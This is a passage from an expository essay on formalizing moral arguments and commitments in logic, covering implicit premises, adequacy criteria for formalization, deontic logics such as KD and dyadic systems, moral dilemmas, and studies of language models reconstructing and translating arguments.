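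In reviews of AI papers, unstated premises are often trivially true, as Ryu and colleagues noted when they built AAR, and one of their scoring methods gives trivial premises no weight. In moral arguments, the dispute can be entirely about these premises. Arguinas contains two handbook arguments about banning animal experiments, one on each side. The reconstructed argument against a ban includes the premise that if animal experiments save human lives, we should not ban them. The one for a ban includes the premise that if vivisection is wrong, no economic or medical gain can justify it. Both arguments are valid but reach opposite conclusions. Many people would reject both premises. For example, someone who thinks of duties as Ross did could hold that hurting animals is prima facie wrong but that a large enough medical benefit would outweigh this.

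A translator can also make any two consistent statements A and B inconsistent by adding the premise A → ¬B. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a language model receives two statements and a label for whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it, then writes the missing steps that would justify the label. This suits the paper's purpose, because human annotators had already marked which statements supported or attacked which. In a consistency check, nobody knows the label yet. A model told that "keep your promises" contradicts "it was fine to lie to the burglar" could supply "everyone has implicitly promised not to lie", and the solver would then confirm the contradiction.

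Premises written by a language model can also connect two statements well without being what the author had in mind. In their study of enthymemes, Feng and Hunter tested whether a solver could derive the claims in a standard dataset. It derived 27.6% of them with no added premise, 29.2% with the premise that the dataset lists as correct, and 56.0% with three steps written by a language model. The model had the claim as input when it wrote the steps, which probably made their wording easier for the software to match.

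A sensible precaution is to label every added premise in the solver's file, as C1 and F1 were in Ana's. If a conflict depends on one of them, the report can include a question such as, "You defended Ana by saying the cyclist needed her. Do you think promises never bind you when someone is in danger?" If the person says no, the conflict with the babysitter verdict disappears, but they still have to explain why the cyclist's need excused Ana.

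### Rebuttals and undercuts

People often accept a connecting premise in general but object to it in a particular case. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to draw arguments as graphs that can record such objections. The graphs distinguish two kinds of attack. A *rebuttal* of "The lawn is wet, therefore it rained" would be that the lawn isn't wet. An *undercut* would be that the sprinkler ran overnight, which disputes the step from the premise to the conclusion but not the premise itself.

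The distinction between rebuttals and undercuts affects how objections should be formalized. Against the argument "Ana promised, so she ought to have gone to the dinner", "She never promised" is a rebuttal, and ¬p translates it well. "Her host had released her from the promise" is an undercut. Someone who says this accepts p and denies O(k), so if the translator has already written p → O(k), the solver reports a contradiction, even though the person has only pointed out an exception. If a graph attaches the objection to the inference, the translator can see that a plain conditional is too strong.

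Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Two annotators rated its unstated premises 2.86 out of 3 on average and its undercuts 2.90, although only eight of the arguments contained undercuts. The graphs varied considerably between runs. On two public benchmarks that require the exact wording of each component, the full system did much worse than an earlier specialized one.

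A plausible added premise can still be ambiguous. In one of the textbook arguments, a college wants to keep its fee income, so a teacher "will have to" pass all the students. The system added the premise that the teacher is "obliged or compelled" to follow the board's priorities. Only "obliged" calls for the operator O. The difference matters because someone could easily believe that the teacher will give in to the board but ought not to.

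### How well models recover moral arguments

Few studies have tested reconstruction on moral arguments. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on whether models share people's moral priorities and neglected whether they can apply moral norms. Some of the same researchers then built a small benchmark for the neglected ability, described in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026). It uses arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The model receives either the premises or the conclusion and must find the other, usually with the relevant passage provided.

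Another language model compared the answers with a reference list and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is a perfect score. All of them were better at recovering premises than conclusions.

Some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one. They also split "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims, and the grader could not match either one to the combined claim. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, for example, raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Scores for five newer models rose to between 0.65 and 0.68 when each used its best format. Kierans and colleagues chose those formats after seeing the results, so the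 figures are optimistic. Using a single improved format for all five raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58.

Even these scores are hard to interpret. The grader agreed only moderately with a human (κ ≈ 0.52), one language model wrote all the reference arguments, and nobody has measured how well human experts would do. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely hurt the models' ability to find conclusions and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these famous arguments. This is a concern for anyone checking their own views, because a model might replace an unusual argument with a similar well-known one.

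The reference arguments can contain errors too, as one about promises does. Its premises are that false belief is bad in itself, that deceiving people and breaking promises cause or attempt to cause false beliefs, and that causing something bad in itself is wrong "in the absence of overriding defeating factors". Its conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. The conclusion omits the qualification about defeating factors, so the premises do not entail it. Someone who accepts the premises can still think that Ana did nothing wrong, because the cyclist's injury was a defeating factor, but that judgment contradicts the conclusion as written.

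## What makes a formalization of a sentence or argument adequate

A missing qualification is an easy fault to recognize once someone points it out. It is harder to choose between two careful translations of the same sentence. Take the principle "Lying is wrong unless it protects someone", and let L(x) mean that x is a lie, P(x) that x protects someone, and W(x) that x is wrong. There are two natural candidates (↔ means "if and only if"):

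- **Weak:** ∀x((L(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) → W(x)). Every lie that protects nobody is wrong.
- **Strong:** ∀x(L(x) → (W(x) ↔ ¬P(x))). A lie that protects nobody is wrong, and a lie that protects someone is not.

Suppose the person who holds this principle also thinks Marta was wrong to protect her brother, a robber, by lying to the police that he had been at home all evening. A solver finds a contradiction between the principle and this verdict with the strong formula, but not with the weak one, which implies nothing about lies that protect someone. Philosophers of logic have proposed several criteria for choosing between such formulas.

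### Truth conditions

The most direct criterion is that the formula and the sentence should be true in the same circumstances. If some lie protects nobody and is not wrong, both formulas are false, and so is the sentence. If all lies that protect nobody are wrong but Marta's lie is wrong too, the weak formula is true and the strong one is false. It is less clear whether the English sentence is true in that case, because "unless" often suggests that the exception reverses the verdict, but a person can add "and sometimes even then" without obviously contradicting themselves.

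Mark Sainsbury's condition is less demanding. *Adequate formalization* (Baumgartner and Lampert 2008) reports that he requires only that the sentence and the formula have the same truth value on an intended interpretation, which for propositional logic means giving each letter the actual truth value of its English sentence. If the same idea applies to properties, the condition could not separate the two formulas in a world where every protective lie happened to be innocent. Sainsbury offers it only as a necessary condition. Brun, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan’s Argument*, compares the sentence and the formula in all possible circumstances, not just the actual ones.

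Words that overlap in meaning complicate this comparison. Many people think that murder is wrong by definition, but if M(x) means "x is a murder", a solver will still include assignments in which something is a murder and not wrong. Brun leaves such combinations out, because it makes no sense to ask what would be true in an impossible situation. Baumgartner and Lampert object that this changes the logic. Their example is "Fury is a horse and no animal", translated as p ∧ ¬q. The formula is not contradictory, but it passes the test as a translation of this contradictory sentence if one ignores the only assignment that makes it true.

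Baumgartner and Lampert therefore require atoms to be logically independent of each other. Their worry is justified in a consistency check. If M(x), "x is murder", and W(x), "x is wrong", are both atoms, a solver allows every combination of their truth values and would return "satisfiable" for "it was murder, but it wasn't wrong". A translator could make that sentence a contradiction by replacing M(x) with K(x) ∧ W(x), "x is a killing and x is wrong". Baumgartner and Lampert concede that ordinary language often offers no such analysis. In those cases, the translator can add ∀x(M(x) → W(x)) as a separate line, which the person whose commitments are being checked can accept or reject.

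### Which inferences come out valid

Other philosophers judge adequacy by comparing inferences. Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, discusses two principles from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. Under *reliability*, a formula is adequate only if every argument it makes valid, as a premise or as the conclusion, is intuitively correct in English. Under *ambitiousness*, a formula is more adequate the more of the intuitively correct arguments it makes valid. Baumgartner and Lampert call the corresponding properties correctness and completeness.

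The two formulas for the principle about lying agree on some inferences and differ on others:

| Inference | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is wrong unless it protects someone. Tom's lie protected nobody. So it was wrong. | Valid | Valid |
| Lying is wrong unless it protects someone. Tom's lie was not wrong. So it protected someone. | Valid | Valid |
| Lying is wrong unless it protects someone. Marta's lie protected someone. So it was not wrong. | Invalid | Valid |
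| Every lie is wrong. So lying is wrong unless it protects someone. | Valid | Invalid |

Anyone who rejects the inference about Marta has to reject the strong formula. But the last inference is a problem for the weak formula. A person who thinks that every lie is wrong is unlikely to agree that lying is wrong unless it protects someone, even though the weak formula follows from their view. Defenders of the weak formula could reply that the sentence is then true but misleading, as "some of the guests left" is when all of them left.

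A person who finds both of these inferences bad needs a third formula. One option is to add ∃x(L(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ ¬W(x)) to the weak formula. Here ∃x means "there is an x", so the addition means that some protective lie is not wrong. This blocks both inferences but makes the principle imply that somebody has actually told such a lie. People can hold the principle without believing that, so the translator would need an operator for possibility.

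Reliability on its own is too easy to satisfy. Baumgartner and Lampert point out that a single letter is always a correct translation. If q stands for the whole sentence "Lying is wrong unless it protects someone", nothing false follows from it, but nothing follows about Tom either. Some kind of completeness has to exclude such formulas, and philosophers disagree about how much to demand:

- Baumgartner and Lampert treat completeness as a necessary condition. Every intuitively valid inference within the text's vocabulary has to come out formally valid, including "Cameron is a mother, so Cameron is a woman".
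- Brun and the logician Ulrich Blau treat it as a sometimes useful guideline, because too much follows from the meaning of ordinary words.
- Peregrin and Svoboda use it only to compare candidates, and only on the kinds of argument that the target logic is supposed to cover.

Infinitely many arguments contain any given sentence, so these tests can show that a formula is inadequate but can only provisionally show that it is adequate. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore test a sample of arguments and consider the result more reliable the larger and more varied the sample is. Reinmuth points out that testing one formula this way requires holding the formulas for all the other sentences fixed, although some of them may be wrong. He proposes criteria that apply to a whole set of formalizations at once, which suits a consistency check because all the commitments already share one dictionary.

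### How much structure to show

Ambitiousness favours detailed formulas, whereas Quine's maxim of shallow analysis, in *Word and Object* (1960), is to expose no more logical structure than the deduction or inquiry at hand requires. If the fact about Marta is "her lie protected someone", P(x) is enough. If it is "her lie protected her brother", the formula needs a relation R(x, y), "x protects y", so that ∃y R(x, y) can follow from that fact.

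The maxim works well when the deduction is known. But a consistency check tests whether a contradiction can be deduced, so nobody knows beforehand what structure the deduction will need. P(x), like the atom for Ana's promise, leaves out the other person involved, so a shallow translation would miss a conflict between the strong formula and the belief that protecting a criminal is always wrong. A sensible compromise is to start with shallow formulas and refine them wherever two commitments mention the same thing.

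Quine held that a paraphrase need not be synonymous with the original. He translated the name "Socrates" in two ways and saw no point in defending either as the right one, because each was useful for different purposes. That attitude is harder to adopt when checking someone's moral commitments for consistency, because a person who is told that they contradict themselves has to be able to recognize the formulas as their own view.

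A formula can remain adequate after it is refined. Brun's *hierarchical* criterion allows two non-equivalent formalizations of a sentence to both be adequate if one is a more specific version of the other, or if a third adequate formalization is more specific than both. Replacing P(x) with ∃y R(x, y) meets this condition.

### Treating like sentences alike

Comparing truth conditions may not be enough to choose between two formulas. Brun discusses an argument traditionally attributed to Augustus De Morgan: every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal. If H(x) means "x is a horse", J(x) "x is an animal" and I(x, y) "x is a head of y", two candidates for the conclusion are:

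- ∀x(∃y(H(y) ∧ I(x, y)) → ∃y(J(y) ∧ I(x, y)))
- ∀x((H(x) ∧ ∃y I(y, x)) → (J(x) ∧ ∃y I(y, x)))

The second formula means "every horse with a head is an animal with a head". Truth conditions don't rule it out, because comparing the two formulas would require knowing whether the English sentence would be true if horses were not animals. Brun instead tests the formula by translating a similar sentence in the same way. The second formula comes from treating "head of a horse" as "horse with a head". Applied to the false sentence "every head of a horse is a horse", this treatment gives ∀x((H(x) ∧ ∃y I(y, x)) → H(x)), which is a logical truth. A systematic method of translation would therefore not produce the second formula.

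The same test is useful for moral principles. Suppose a person holds that lying is wrong unless it protects someone and that breaking a promise is wrong unless it protects someone. They also condemn one protective lie and one protective breach of promise. If a translator used the strong pattern for lying and the weak one for promises, the solver would find a contradiction in the person's views on lying but not in their views on promises. Unless the person can explain the difference, it comes from the translator's choice of patterns.

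Brun acknowledges that this rule presupposes an account of which sentences are alike. He thinks the criteria ultimately require an effective procedure that translates sentences based on their structure. Baumgartner and Lampert doubt that such a procedure is possible, because a translation depends on how the text is interpreted, and that varies with context. Language models can take context into account, but there is no guarantee that they will translate similar sentences into similar formulas.

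### The circularity problem

All these tests depend on judgments that someone has already made. To check whether the strong formula is correct, the person must first judge whether the principle, together with the fact that Marta's lie protected someone, implies that the lie was not wrong. But formalization was supposed to help settle questions of that kind.

Baumgartner and Lampert conclude that logic can make a person's reasoning explicit but cannot correct it. Whenever a formula conflicts with an informal judgment, they think the formula has to change. They accept that on this view there are no informal fallacies, only inadequate formalizations of arguments. This would seriously undermine consistency checking, because a person who learned that their principle contradicts their verdict on Marta would always be right to answer that the two seem compatible.

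The usual reply is to apply reflective equilibrium to logic, as Nelson Goodman did before Rawls applied it to morality. We then revise formulas and judgments in light of each other, treating neither as final. Brun's *Reconstructing Arguments* (2014) uses the method to model and justify the steps of a reconstruction, including formalization. Peregrin and Svoboda similarly begin by presuming that some formalizations are correct, use them to test others, and revise the first ones if necessary. *A Wide-Reflective-Equilibrium Conception of Reconstructive Formalization* (2014) also uses background beliefs about the author of the text. For example, if Marta's critic has always condemned people who shield criminals, we have a reason to doubt the strong formula.

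Baumgartner and Lampert object that criteria are only rules of thumb if other considerations can override them. Others doubt the use of reflective equilibrium in logic generally. Martin, in *Reflective Equilibrium in Logic*, finds it unclear what counts as the data, and Dicher (2020) argues that work in logic is too abstract and theoretical for the method to guide it. Dicher's objection is about choosing a logical theory, so it has less force against someone who only wants to translate a sentence.

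Marta's case shows when the reply works. Suppose that, before anyone mentioned Marta, the person considered a neighbour who lied to a burglar to protect his children, and agreed that the principle by itself implied that this lie was not wrong. That judgment supports the strong formula independently of Marta's case. When the solver then finds a contradiction, the person cannot claim that the principle implied nothing about protective lies without withdrawing what they said about the neighbour. They could give up the verdict on Marta, or explain that by "someone" they meant someone innocent, which changes the key for P(x) and may affect other verdicts.

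The circle is therefore harmless if the judgments supporting a formula are about different, simpler inferences than the disputed one. Similarly, a solver could show that ten principles are inconsistent when a person has tested each one on easy cases but has no opinion about all ten together. In a case like this, it seems possible to judge a formalization without informal judgments about the whole context, though Baumgartner and Lampert would disagree.

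The reply fails if the only evidence for the strong formula is the inference about Marta, or if people can change the translation whenever they dislike the result. Writing down the person's judgments about sample inferences before running the solver is a simple safeguard.

### What a program can test

Once a list of inferences has been judged, software can do much of the testing. A solver can check which of the inferences a formula makes valid. Software can also look for a proof that two candidate formulas are equivalent, and check whether one formula results from adding detail to another. A reader has to choose the sample of inferences, judge them in English, and decide which atoms are independent and which sentences are alike. A language model can attempt these tasks, as in GAAR's comparison of premises with the original text and in other automated fidelity tests. But a model's judgment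 is at best evidence of what people usually mean by a sentence, and the person whose commitments are being formalized may mean something else.

The logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller built a method called *computational hermeneutics* around this division of labour. A person drafts a formalization of an argument. A theorem prover looks for a proof of the conclusion, and a model finder looks for a situation in which the premises are all true, or one in which they are true and the conclusion is false. The person uses the results to revise a formula, add a premise or change the logic, and repeats the process. Like Peregrin and Svoboda, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller judge each sentence's formula by the inferences it supports in the argument as a whole. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework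 that makes even the logic easy to replace.

The largest case study in that paper is an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. He tried to show that anyone who acts at all is committed to recognizing other people's rights. In outline:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose whatever.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as good.
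4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so every agent has it.

The formalization must specify what "good", "need" and "right" mean. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translate a right to freedom and well-being as an obligation that nobody interfere with either. They also need an explicit premise to get from what an agent necessarily regards as good to what ought to be the case. With these additions, the prover derives the conclusion, and the model finder confirms that the premises are consistent.

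This makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Critics have attacked the step from 3 to 4 most, and someone who thinks that I can need a thing without having a right to it can now reject a specific premise. The proof cannot show that Gewirth would have accepted this premise in this form. It is charitable to look for a reading that makes a philosopher's argument valid, but doing the same to make a person's commitments consistent would be too charitable, because we could nearly always find such a reading if we had enough freedom to reinterpret "wrong" or "protects".

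### A logic for Kant's universal law test

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) formalizes a moral procedure instead of a particular argument. Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". In Olson's logic, a maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows when the agent wills to act on it and also wills that everyone with the same purpose do the same. Here a contradiction shows that an act is wrong, not that somebody's moral views are inconsistent.

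One of Olson's three examples is Karli, who wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan to repay it. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money make a false promise to someone.
2. Someone else wants travel money, so someone makes a false promise.
3. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes promises.
4. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli's would not.
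5. But in acting on her maxim, Karli wills that her promise bring in the money, which contradicts step 4.

The logic relies on general rules about willing, for example that an agent who wills something also wills what follows from it, and on the factual statements in steps 2 to 4. It contains no rule against lying or false promises. Olson also had to choose an interpretation of Kant, and used the one that Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, in which the contradiction is that the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it. Other interpreters look for an action that would then be inconceivable, or for a conflict with natural human purposes.

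This formalization is faulty by the criterion of reliability. The formula for step 3 means that if anyone makes a single false promise, nobody believes any promise. Since somebody has made a false promise, it follows that nobody believes promises. Even an honest promise to repay would then not bring in money, so by the same reasoning it would be impermissible to make one for that purpose. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". A program could have found this fault, but only if its test cases had included honest promises.

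Describing the maxim is a harder problem. In another example, Karli murders a rival for a job, and the logic correctly forbids it. Olson notes that if the murder were described as "destroying a collection of cells", which is also accurate, the maxim might come out permissible. Some philosophers argue that choosing the right description takes moral judgment, so the procedure may need some of the judgment it was meant to replace.

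In the third example, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so as to have time for leisure. The logic forbids this too, and Olson infers that Karli must help someone. But the formula for this conclusion still contains the original purpose, so it literally means that Karli must help someone in order to have time for leisure, a strange motive for a Kantian duty. The step follows from Olson's definition of obligation, so a proof checker would accept it, and a reader can find the difference only by comparing the formula with the English sentence.

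## How the choice of logic decides what counts as inconsistent

Z3's result for Ana's file depended on the rules of the logic as well as the formulas. The file contained no rules about obligation, so the solver did not detect the clash between her two duties. Logicians have proposed many such rules and disagree about most of them, so two people could accept the same formulas for Ana's case and disagree about whether those formulas are consistent.

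### Logics without rules for "ought"

Z3 did find the conflict between C3 and the O(k) that follows from C1 and F1. Deriving it requires only the "if … then" and "not" of propositional logic, so it appears in any logic that treats C1 as a strict conditional.

First-order logic can express C1 in its general form, which covers every promise and not just Ana's. If Promised(x, y) means that x has promised to do y, and Ought(x, y) means that x ought to do y, C1 becomes ∀x∀y(Promised(x, y) → Ought(x, y)). But first-order logic treats Ought as an ordinary relation, like "x is taller than y", and has no special rules for it. Farjami and colleagues point out that even the step from being obliged to submit an assignment to being permitted to submit it requires an extra axiom. They call this approach *logic-external* because the rules about obligation are added as premises, whereas a *logic-internal*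 approach makes them part of the logic itself.

To find the clash between Ana's duties in first-order logic, a translator would have to add a premise such as "if someone ought to do each of two things, they can do both". This takes more work, but because the premise has its own label, the solver can list it among the conflicting lines and the person can reject it.

### Standard deontic logic

KD adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic:

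- **K:** O(a → b) → (O(a) → O(b)). If it is obligatory that a implies b, and a is obligatory, then b is obligatory.
- **D:** ¬(O(a) ∧ O(¬a)). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if a is a logical truth, so is O(a).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these principles in terms of possible worlds. O(a) is true when a is true in every morally acceptable world, and D requires that there be at least one such world.

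Two further principles follow. *Aggregation* means that O(a) and O(b) together entail O(a ∧ b), because if a and b are each true in every acceptable world, so is a ∧ b. *Closure under logical consequence* means that if a logically entails b, then O(a) entails O(b).

Closure under logical consequence isn't quite enough for Ana. There is no logical contradiction in attending a dinner and helping a cyclist; she just could not do both that evening. KD has no symbol for this kind of necessity, so it needs one more principle, *closure under necessary consequence*: □(a → b) → (O(a) → O(b)). The two duties then lead to a contradiction:

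1. O(k), from C1 and F1.
2. O(h), from C2 and F2.
3. □(h → ¬k), from F3. If Ana helps, she necessarily misses the dinner.
4. O(¬k), from 2 and 3 by closure under necessary consequence.
5. ¬O(¬k), from 1 by D.

A second route to contradiction uses aggregation, which turns O(k) and O(h) into O(k ∧ h). F3 makes k ∧ h impossible, so there is a contradiction if "ought" implies "can". Most of the debate about moral dilemmas has focused on this second route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that focus as odd, because the principles used in the first route are more plausibly true by definition.

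Neither proof uses C3. C3 follows in KD from the duty to help, because O(¬k) and D entail ¬O(k). So if the person gave up C3 in response to the first file, the remaining five sentences would be satisfiable in propositional logic but still inconsistent in KD. To restore consistency in KD, the person would have to qualify C1 or C2, or dispute one of the facts.

Some sensible statements are also inconsistent in KD. One example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the advice that you can skip a meeting but ought to attend. If m is "you attend", the obvious translation is P(¬m) ∧ O(m). But P(¬m) is equivalent to ¬O(m), so the translation is a contradiction. This happens because "ought" in this sentence is weaker than "must", and KD has only one operator for both. Another example is "nothing is obligatory", which seems to have been true before there were any rational agents. It is inconsistent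 in KD because necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory.

### A weaker logic without aggregation

If someone thinks Ana really was under both obligations, dropping D from KD is not enough to make that view workable. Aggregation would still combine O(k) and O(¬k) into O(k ∧ ¬k), and since a contradiction entails everything, closure would then make everything obligatory. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. Dropping only aggregation would not work either, because the five-line proof above uses D but not aggregation.

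A weak deontic logic called P (not the permission operator) drops both D and aggregation. It keeps the principle ¬O(⊥), where ⊥ stands for any contradiction, so no single obligation can be self-contradictory. In KD this principle is equivalent to D, because aggregation turns O(a) and O(¬a) into O(⊥). Without aggregation, ¬O(⊥) is weaker than D.

With closure under necessary consequence added, the first four lines of Ana's proof are still valid, so she ought to attend and ought not to attend. But the fifth line requires D, which this logic lacks. The only other way to derive a contradiction is to combine the two obligations into O(k ∧ ¬k), and the logic doesn't allow that either. Her duties are therefore consistent. C3 is still inconsistent with C1 and F1, because that contradiction can be derived without any rules about obligation.

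Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, explains the difference between the two logics. Both can be based on a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse. The logic is KD if the ranking must meet certain conditions, one of which is that any two worlds are comparable, and P if there are no such conditions. Roughly, if the worlds where Ana attends aren't comparable with those where she helps, each group can be at the top of its own branch of the ranking and support an obligation.

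The weaker logic also loses some inferences that people want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. You also ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be the case that if you visit him, you give him a letter. You plainly ought to give Tom the letter, but without aggregation this doesn't follow, even though the conflicting promises have nothing to do with Tom.

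Bas van Fraassen proposed a compromise, *consistent aggregation*, which combines two obligations only if they are logically compatible. Van der Torre and Tan discuss a problem with this rule, which they call van Fraassen's paradox. Let r be "Ana burns down the restaurant". By closure, O(k) entails O(k ∨ r), "Ana ought to attend or burn down the restaurant". This is compatible with O(¬k), so the rule combines them into an obligation not to attend and to burn down the restaurant. Deontic explosion therefore returns, at least for anything compatible with missing the dinner. More recent systems, called adaptive logics, keep most of KD's inferences and suspend them only for the obligations that conflict.

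### Conditional obligations

C1 gives Ana a duty if she made a promise, and C2 gives her another if someone is in danger. So far the formulas have put these conditions outside the operator, as in p → O(k). *Dyadic* deontic logic instead uses a two-place operator, O(b/a), which means that b is obligatory given a. On a common account, O(b/a) is true when b is true in all the best worlds where a is true. Logicians developed these systems largely because of Roderick Chisholm's puzzle about duties that arise when someone violates another duty.

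If C1 is translated as O(k/p) and C2 as O(h/d), all six sentences can be true together. In the best worlds where Ana has made the promise, nobody gets hurt and she attends. In the best worlds where the cyclist is in danger, she helps. In the best worlds where both conditions hold, she helps and misses the dinner. So ¬O(k/p ∧ d) is true. This is a good translation of C3 because it means that Ana had no obligation to attend, given everything that happened that evening.

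But C1 is now a weaker principle, since O(k/p) doesn't settle what Ana ought to do when she has both made a promise and someone is in danger. Defeasible rules can also leave room for exceptions. Someone who believes that promises bind in all circumstances also accepts O(k/p ∧ d), which contradicts C3. If that person holds C2 just as strictly, the two duties conflict under the same condition, as they did in KD.

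Another problem is how to derive an actual obligation from a conditional one, since p and O(k/p) do not entail O(k) in this kind of logic. Critics question the use of a principle that nobody can ever apply. A common response is to allow the inference when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. But by the time Ana finds the cyclist, both the promise and the injury are settled. If O(k/p) and O(h/d) are still true at that point, she has both obligations again. The translator therefore has to decide whether C1 applies when Ana makes a promise or when she has to act.

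Here is how the commitments fare in each logic, given F1 to F3:

| Logic | Principles about obligation | C1 with C3 | C1 with C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | None | Conflict | No conflict |
| First-order | None, unless someone adds them | Conflict | No conflict |
| KD with closure under necessary consequence | D, aggregation, closure | Conflict | Conflict |
| Weak logic P with the same closure | ¬O(⊥), closure | Conflict | No conflict |
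| Dyadic, with O(k/p) and O(h/d) | Obligations depend on the best worlds where the condition holds | No conflict | No conflict |
| Dyadic, with both duties strict | Same | Conflict | Conflict |

### Are there genuine moral dilemmas?

A philosophical dispute underlies the choice between KD and a weaker logic. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines a genuine dilemma as a situation where an agent does something morally wrong whatever she does, and where blame or guilt would be appropriate. Ana's case probably isn't one, since most people think that helping the cyclist overrides the promise. A better candidate comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same duty to each child, so it makes little sense to claim that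 one duty overrides the other.

Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real, partly by appealing to what people feel afterwards. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she does wrong either way. The argument is weakest where it infers wrongdoing from appropriate feelings. Ana might reasonably feel bad about missing the dinner and owe her host an apology even if she had no obligation to attend.

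Opponents such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman hold that the principles behind the contradictions are true by virtue of what "ought" means, so no dilemma is possible. They can say that Sophie ought to save one child *or* the other. If s and t stand for saving each child, O(s ∨ t) holds but neither O(s) nor O(t) does, which is consistent in KD. This is convincing in milder cases. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can save only one, few people would say she does wrong whichever she saves.

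Defenders of dilemmas have to reject at least one of the principles. Williams and van Fraassen rejected aggregation, while E. J. Lemmon rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". Either move blocks the proof that uses O(k ∧ h), but not the five-line proof. To block that one, defenders have to reject D or closure under necessary consequence, and they usually reject closure. Even Lemmon was reluctant to give up D, because he thought a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the only reason to reject a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, the two sides have reached a standoff.

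They also disagree about whether a person who faces a dilemma has inconsistent principles. On Marcus's view, the principles can be consistent, since there may be some possible world where people can follow all of them. KD with closure under necessary consequence is more demanding. One way to build such a logic is to define O(a) as "necessarily, if all moral demands are met, a is true", and to add the axiom that it is possible to meet all moral demands. The relevant possibilities are those open to Ana that evening, so the axiom denies that she could be in a dilemma.

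A solver running KD would therefore report a contradiction in Williams's view without giving him any reason to abandon it. For someone who believes that doing one's duty is always possible, C1 and C2 do conflict, but a solver running the weak logic would not detect this.

It would be fairer to ask the person first, preferably about a case other than the one in dispute, such as whether the swimmer did wrong in saving only one of the drowning strangers. Sayre-McCord's definition suggests also asking what they mean by "wrong". He notes that the less "wrong" implies about blame, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. Someone who thinks Ana broke an obligation but deserves no blame could accept O(k), so their "did nothing wrong" in C3 should not be translated as ¬O(k).

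### LogiKEy: many logics in one system

LogiKEy, the framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, defines deontic logics inside *higher-order logic*, whose formulas can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. This avoids the considerable work of building a separate solver for each deontic logic.

The method treats every sentence as a property that a possible world has or lacks. For example, "Ana attends" is a property of the worlds where she attends. For KD, the user defines O(k) as true at a world if k is true at every world acceptable from it. To add D, the user writes one more line requiring every world to have at least one acceptable world. The user can still write O(k), while an existing theorem prover such as Isabelle/HOL works with the definition.

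Changing the logic means changing these definitions. Deleting the extra line removes D, but removing aggregation requires a new definition of O, because aggregation holds whenever "obligatory" means "true in all acceptable worlds". LogiKEy keeps the logic, the moral or legal theory, and the cases in three separate layers. If a case gives an unacceptable result, the user can revise either the theory or the logic.

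Higher-order logic is *undecidable*, so no program can settle every question in it. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, this often causes little trouble in practice, because simple problems in deontic logic remain simple when converted to higher-order logic, and the provers pass them to faster specialized solvers.

The main benefit for someone checking Ana's case is being able to test the same commitments under several logics. A conflict that appears in all of them, like the one between a strict C1 and C3, does not depend on the dispute about dilemmas. If a conflict appears only in KD, the report to Ana should name the principle that produces it.

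### An experiment with four logics

Farjami and colleagues used LogiKEy to test how the choice of logic affects a pipeline of language models and theorem provers. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation connecting them. Forty-seven were about bioethics, including 13 about euthanasia. The rest covered deontic and other modalities, default reasoning, common sense and classical logic.

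A language model translated each case into one of four logics, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion. Two of the logics were first-order logic and KD. The other two were the dyadic logics DDLE and DDL_CJ. DDL_CJ, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, separates what ought ideally to be done from what ought to be done now. If the proof failed, the model rewrote the explanation and tried again, up to three times. The table shows the percentage of cases proved. The domain figures are for GPT-4o.

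| Cases | First-order | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Common sense (10) | 80 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Default reasoning (17) | 71 | 76 | 65 | 88 |
| Modalities (24) | 46 | 92 | 58 | 63 |
| Bioethics (47) | 13 | 77 | 38 | 83 |
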